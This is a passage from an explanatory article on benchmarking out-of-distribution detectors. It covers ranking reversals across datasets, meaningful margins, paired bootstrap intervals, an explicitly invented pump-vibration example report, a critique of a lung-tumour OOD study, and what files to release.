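| Worst of 16 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 89 |

Mahalanobis has the best average, but it is the worst detector in the table on photographs like ImageNet's. All seven detectors had an FPR@95 above 80% on at least one dataset. The order of the averages also depends on which datasets are included. Without the handwritten digits, NegLabel has a better average than Mahalanobis (34.3% versus 37.3%).

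In a larger experiment with three vision-language models and 13 groups of data, the winning detector changed with the model in seven of the groups. Noise from the choice of test images is not the main reason. In 33 of the 39 combinations of model and group, the winner had a probability above 95% of being the true winner of its test, based on paired resamples and without correction for multiple comparisons.

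De la Jara and colleagues trace many of the reversals to what each detector measures. MCM applies a softmax to the match scores, so its result doesn't change when every score rises by the same amount. An image that matches three classes at 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 gets the same MCM score as one that matches them at 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. MCM therefore measures how far the highest match score is above the others, which works well on ImageNet. MaxLogit uses the highest match score itself, which works better on birds. NegLabel also compares each image with words from a dictionary database that describe things outside the ID classes. It picked nearly the same words for every ID dataset tested, and they helped on ImageNet but not on handwritten digits.

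The exact figures need some caution because most of the 17 tests shared one pool of OOD images, and nobody removed images that belonged to the ID classes. Those tests therefore partly measure how detectors respond to a change of image source. But the official OpenOOD tests for ImageNet-1K, CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits, which don't share this problem, also have different winners.

De la Jara and colleagues then built a wrapper that makes a detector flag an image if either how high its best match scores or how distinct that match is looks unusual. Applied unchanged to a second vision-language model, the wrapper lowered MCM's average FPR@95 by 14.3 points, with an interval of 13.4 to 15.5, but it made MCM worse on both ImageNet tasks.

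Rankings can also fail to transfer because no detector works at all. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) applied 15 detectors, many developed for images, to networks that predict properties of materials, such as refractive index. The OOD materials, such as carbides, differed from the ID ones in composition or crystal structure. The best detector, which measures the angle to the nearest training example, had an average AUROC of 0.531 over 264 combinations of property, network and type of OOD material. Every detector's median AUROC was within 0.01 of chance.

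To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD examples. Its AUROC averaged about 0.60 for two of the five properties, so the networks' features contained some information that the detectors missed. For the other three it averaged 0.50 or slightly less, which suggests that the features contained almost no information to detect. Differences between detectors on those three properties are mostly noise. Counting wins is also misleading here. A detector that uses only the length of the feature vector won 23 of the 264 combinations with an average AUROC of 0.500, while a kNN detector that averaged 0.512 won only 13.

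### When is a difference big enough to matter?

The second-best detector in the materials benchmark averaged 0.526, which is 0.005 below the best. Each detector's score had a standard deviation of 0.001 over three training runs, so the gap is large compared with the noise from retraining. But the difference should not matter to a laboratory choosing between them, because neither can reliably recognise an unfamiliar material.

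A test can check whether a lead is large enough to matter by using a margin, the smallest difference that would affect a decision. Neuhof and Benjamini use 2 points of accuracy as an example, and test whether one model leads by more than that instead of by more than zero. The margin must come from knowledge of the application or from separate data, because a developer who has seen the results can choose a margin small enough for their preferred detector to pass.

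Comparing the interval with the margin is more informative than labeling a result "significant" or "not significant". With a margin of 1 point, TriScore's lead over GEN on the network described earlier (0.07 to 0.82 points) is real but too small to matter. Detector C's lead over D (1 to 5 points) is also real, but with a margin of 2 points it may or may not be large enough to matter. An interval from −3 to 4 points would not show which detector is better or whether the difference is large enough to matter.

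The required margin should also depend on how much computation the better detector needs and how well it withstands attacks. TriScore runs the classifier on three versions of every image and computes a gradient for each, while GEN needs only the output the classifier has already produced. On the same network, TriScore flagged 6.8% of the attacked images at a threshold that flags 5% of ID images. When Gursoy and Mansard designed an attack against TriScore, 86% to 99% of the altered images, depending on the network, fooled the classifier and escaped detection. For someone worried about deliberate attacks, this weakness matters far more than a lead of 0.44 points.

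The hospital can convert the difference in AUROC into a number of X-rays. Suppose it takes 100,000 X-rays a year, of which 100 show the wrong body part, and sets each detector's threshold to accept 95% of good chest X-rays. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, detector C misses about 37 of the 100 and detector D about 46, and both raise about 5,000 false alarms. Switching from D to C would catch roughly ten more wrong X-rays a year, with a range of 3 to 16 based on the interval for the difference in AUROC. Whether that is worth the switch depends on what happens to the X-rays a detector misses. If a radiologist looks at every image anyway, the hospital might gain more from a detector with fewer false alarms.

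## What should a complete benchmark report contain?

Readers can't judge whether one detector beats another without knowing which data the team held out, what the interval covers and which choices the team made before seeing the results. The example below follows an invented benchmark, with invented figures, from plan to published table.

An engineering team wants to detect faults in a water pump from its vibration. It has about 26 hours of recordings of the healthy pump and a small neural network that recognises which of four speeds the pump is running at. The team will compare kNN and Mahalanobis, two detectors that use the network's features. Its OOD data are recordings of three faults: a worn bearing, cavitation (bubbles forming in the water) and a loose mounting bolt.

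### The plan

The team first writes down its claim: "At other times on this pump, under similar conditions, Mahalanobis separates normal vibration from these three faults better than kNN, on average." It cuts the healthy recording into 72 regions of 20 minutes, with two-minute guard gaps, and randomly assigns 36 regions to fitting and 36 to testing. For each test region $g$, it computes

$$D_g = \text{AUROC}_g^{\text{Mahalanobis}} - \text{AUROC}_g^{\text{kNN}}$$

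Both AUROCs compare that region's windows with the same fixed OOD set, and the team averages each over the three faults and five training runs. It wants to estimate the mean of $D_g$ over all regions like these.

If $D_g$ has a standard deviation $s$ between regions, a 95% interval with half-width $h$ needs about

$$G = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{h}\right)^2$$

regions. A pilot on ten other regions gave $s$ = 0.06. For a half-width of 0.02, the formula gives 34.6, so the team needs about 35 regions, and its 36 are enough. But ten regions give only a rough estimate of $s$. If the differences are normally distributed, the 95% interval for $s$ runs from 0.041 to 0.110, and the required number of regions from 17 to 116.

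Longer regions would slightly reduce the number of regions needed. Miller gives a planning formula for language-model tests that separates real differences between questions from noise in the answers to each one, and the same approach works for regions and windows. Suppose real differences between regions have a standard deviation of 0.05, and having only 60 test windows per region adds noise of 0.033, for a combined standard deviation of 0.06. Doubling the number of windows would reduce the requirement from 35 regions to 30 if the new windows are independent. Even with unlimited windows, the team would need about 24 regions.

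The interval will not cover variation from new training runs, a different fit set, other faults, other pumps or wear over the coming year. *StrictPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade reasoning steps, has a good example of how to word this limit. Its intervals cover the sampling of questions, "not variation over new checkpoints, training runs, generators, or new edit constructions".

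The team also chooses its main result and a margin of 1 point of AUROC in advance. Few teams do this. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had declared a margin. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) went further and specified five predictions before its experiments on OOD data and attacks, including that its own scores would not beat Mahalanobis on far-OOD data. Such a prediction makes it harder to claim after a failure that the method was never meant to succeed there.

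For comparison, the team adds a random split. It puts a random half of each test region's 120 windows in the ID test set, 2,160 windows in all, and the detectors learn from the other half. The contiguous split uses the same test windows, but the detectors learn from 2,160 windows in the 36 fitting regions, so the fit set is the same size under both splits.

### Two tables from the same data

A poor report of the results might contain only this:

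| Detector | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| kNN | 96.9 ± 0.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.4 ± 0.4 |

> Results on the pump benchmark.

A reader would choose kNN. The table omits that the results come from random splits and that the ± figures are standard deviations over five training runs.

A good report of the same experiment looks like this:

| OOD source | OOD windows | Split | kNN | Mahalanobis | Difference (95% interval) |
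|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 600 | Contiguous | 83.1 | 88.9 | 5.8 (3.2 to 8.4) |
| Cavitation | 600 | Contiguous | 90.2 | 93.6 | 3.4 (1.2 to 5.6) |
| Loose bolt | 600 | Contiguous | 87.6 | 88.6 | 1.0 (−1.5 to 3.5) |
| Average | 1,800 | Contiguous | 87.0 | 90.4 | 3.4 (1.4 to 5.4) |
| Worn bearing | 600 | Random | 96.0 | 91.8 | −4.2 (−5.2 to −3.2) |
| Cavitation | 600 | Random | 98.4 | 95.7 | −2.7 (−3.4 to −2.0) |
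| Loose bolt | 600 | Random | 96.3 | 92.7 | −3.6 (−4.7 to −2.5) |
| Average | 1,800 | Random | 96.9 | 93.4 | −3.5 (−4.3 to −2.7) |

> AUROC is in percent, averaged over 36 test regions and five training runs. The ID test set has 2,160 ten-second windows, 60 per region, and is the same for both splits. The fit set has 2,160 windows, either from 36 other regions at least two minutes away (contiguous) or from the test regions (random). Differences are Mahalanobis AUROC minus kNN AUROC. We computed 95% percentile intervals from 10,000 bootstrap resamples of whole test regions, using the same resamples for both detectors and keeping the networks, fit sets and OOD windows fixed. We chose the contiguous average as the main result before testing and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

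Mahalanobis outperforms kNN on the main result, and the whole interval for the difference lies above the 1-point margin. The loose-bolt interval includes zero, so the team should not claim an advantage on every fault. kNN's lead under the random split matters only if future windows will have near-copies in the fit set, which is unlikely when monitoring a pump next month. Platte and colleagues report their random-split results as an upper bound and always give the overlap between windows beside them. That overlap is zero in the pump benchmark.

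Before computing the intervals, the team averages the five runs within each region, so that 36 regions do not count as 180. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests AI agents on biological data, also averages repeated attempts at each task. The team then reports the average difference for each run, which under the contiguous split was 2.6, 3.1, 3.3, 3.8 and 4.2 points. Adding the variation between runs to the variation between regions widens the main interval only slightly, to about 1.3 to 5.5 points.

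A shorter caption can still cover the essentials. One caption in *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine vision and language, gives the number of resamples and the number of items per task. It also states that whole tracks are resampled for the object-tracking task.

### Why "95% bootstrap interval" is not enough

*Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) tests RF-Deep, a detector that flags scans that a network for outlining lung tumours should not process. RF-Deep is a random forest, a collection of decision trees, trained on the network's features and a few labelled OOD scans. With scans for pulmonary embolism (blood clots in the lungs) as the OOD data, its AUROC was 95.8%, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 92.6% to 98.5%.

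Bomatter and colleagues compute bootstrap intervals by resampling individual test images. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan computed theirs over 100 runs with different random seeds, to reflect "sampling variability across different train-validation splits". Their interval could be the range that contains the middle 95% of the 100 results, or an interval for the average result. The first is much more likely, because another table in the paper gives the same figures as a percentile interval across runs. In that case, if the results are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 1.5 points, and an interval for the average would run only from 95.5 to 96.1.

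The interval also reflects different sources of variation for different detectors. RF-Deep's forest is trained on new scans in each run, so its interval includes variation from training. The softmax baseline has nothing to retrain, so its interval reflects only which scans were in the test set. Neither interval includes variation from retraining the tumour network, which stayed fixed.

The intervals may also be too narrow for a claim about new patients, because each run appears to have tested 98 of the same 140 ID scans. An average over 98 scans drawn from a fixed pool of 140 varies only about 0.65 times as much as an average over 140 new scans. Retraining the forest does add some variation.

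The study's comparison between detectors also needs more explanation. The text describes a lead of 4 to 7 points over the next best method, with intervals that do not overlap. But in the results table, RF-Deep has an AUROC of 93.3% (89.9 to 96.0) on chest scans from patients without COVID-19, and a forest using hand-designed image features has 91.3% (87.1 to 94.4). RF-Deep's lead there is 2.0 points, and the intervals overlap. RF-Deep may still be reliably better. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan used matching seeds for all the methods, so they could check this without new experiments by subtracting the two AUROCs within each run and reporting the spread of the differences.

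The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) has a checklist for authors that covers most of this. Under it, authors should state which sources of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, what they assumed, and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors. Authors may answer "no" and still have their paper accepted.

### What to release

With the following files, a reader can recompute every interval in the pump table, or replace it with a different one:

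- The split file lists the region, time and set of every window, including those in the guard gaps.
- The score file has one row for each combination of window, detector, training run and split, with the window's region and source. The pump benchmark has 79,200 scores, which fit in a few megabytes.
- A configuration file records the seeds, software versions, preprocessing and detector settings.
- A short text explains how the team chose the settings, the checkpoints and the main result.
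- The code turns the score file into the published table.

A complete report should include the score file as well as averages. Mittag and colleagues publish their code, trained model, configuration and results for each test condition. Readers can use those results to recompute an average over conditions, but to compute an interval over regions or runs, they need the results for each region or run. *World Models in Words* (2026), which examines how models describe physical changes, releases a record for every test example and a separate file of full intervals, which keeps its main tables short.

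Raw outputs also let a team correct its own mistakes. Platte and colleagues found that two of their analysis notebooks had multiplied some precision figures by 0.8 or 0.7, for no stated reason. They reversed the scaling and could confirm the correction for one set of results, using stored counts of right and wrong predictions. They could not recover the seeds, the training algorithm or the input normalisation, because they had not logged them.

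The selection rule matters because it can change the result. Dumitriu and colleagues compared the best model for recognising dangerous currents with the best model for locating them. The gap was 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale when they picked both models on validation data, and 0.22 when they picked them on test data. They published both figures and labelled the second optimistic.

Scoring code can matter even more. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting a language model's answers from its text, the model's measured accuracy on one mathematics test rose from 23% to 57%.

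Developers may train on test labels if they are released. *VANTAGE-Bench* keeps its labels on a private server for this reason. An OOD benchmark that does the same should also compute paired intervals on the server for every submission, because outsiders cannot compute them without the labels. In its guidelines for benchmark papers, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to consider whether another team could re-run the benchmark. It strongly encourages authors to release benchmark code but does not always require it.

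### If the team cannot retrain its models

Most of these requirements need no training. For a team with one fixed network, they rank as follows, from cheapest to most expensive:

| Rank | Requirement | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State the claim, counts, selection rules and what the interval leaves out | Writing |
| 2 | Release the split file and scores | A few hours of tidying |
| 3 | Report paired differences by region and OOD source | Seconds of computing on saved scores |
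| 4 | Report both splits | Compute features once, then refit both detectors |
| 5 | Redraw the fit regions | Many refits, but no network training |
| 6 | Add regions or OOD sources | New recordings and labels |
| 7 | Repeat the training | Beyond this team's means |

The first three should be the minimum for any benchmark. For the third, the pump team can use *evalci* (2026), a free Python library that runs paired bootstrap and permutation tests on a table with one row per test item. It was written for language models, whose scores are averages over items. Because an AUROC is not an average over items, the team should instead give the library one row per region, containing each detector's AUROC in that region.

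The fourth requirement works fully only if the network itself never trained on windows from the test regions, as with a public network trained without data from the pump. Otherwise the team should disclose the overlap and say that its contiguous result may be too high.

For the fifth, the team can redraw whole fitting regions, refit both detectors and record how much the AUROC difference changes. When Lee and Kang redrew fit sets, the average change in scores varied by only about 1% to 4% across ten seeds. One seed may therefore be enough to estimate that average, but it cannot show how much the AUROC difference would change if the network were retrained.

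For the sixth, more hours of recordings from the healthy pump would narrow the interval for these three faults, but a claim about faults in general would need recordings of other faults.
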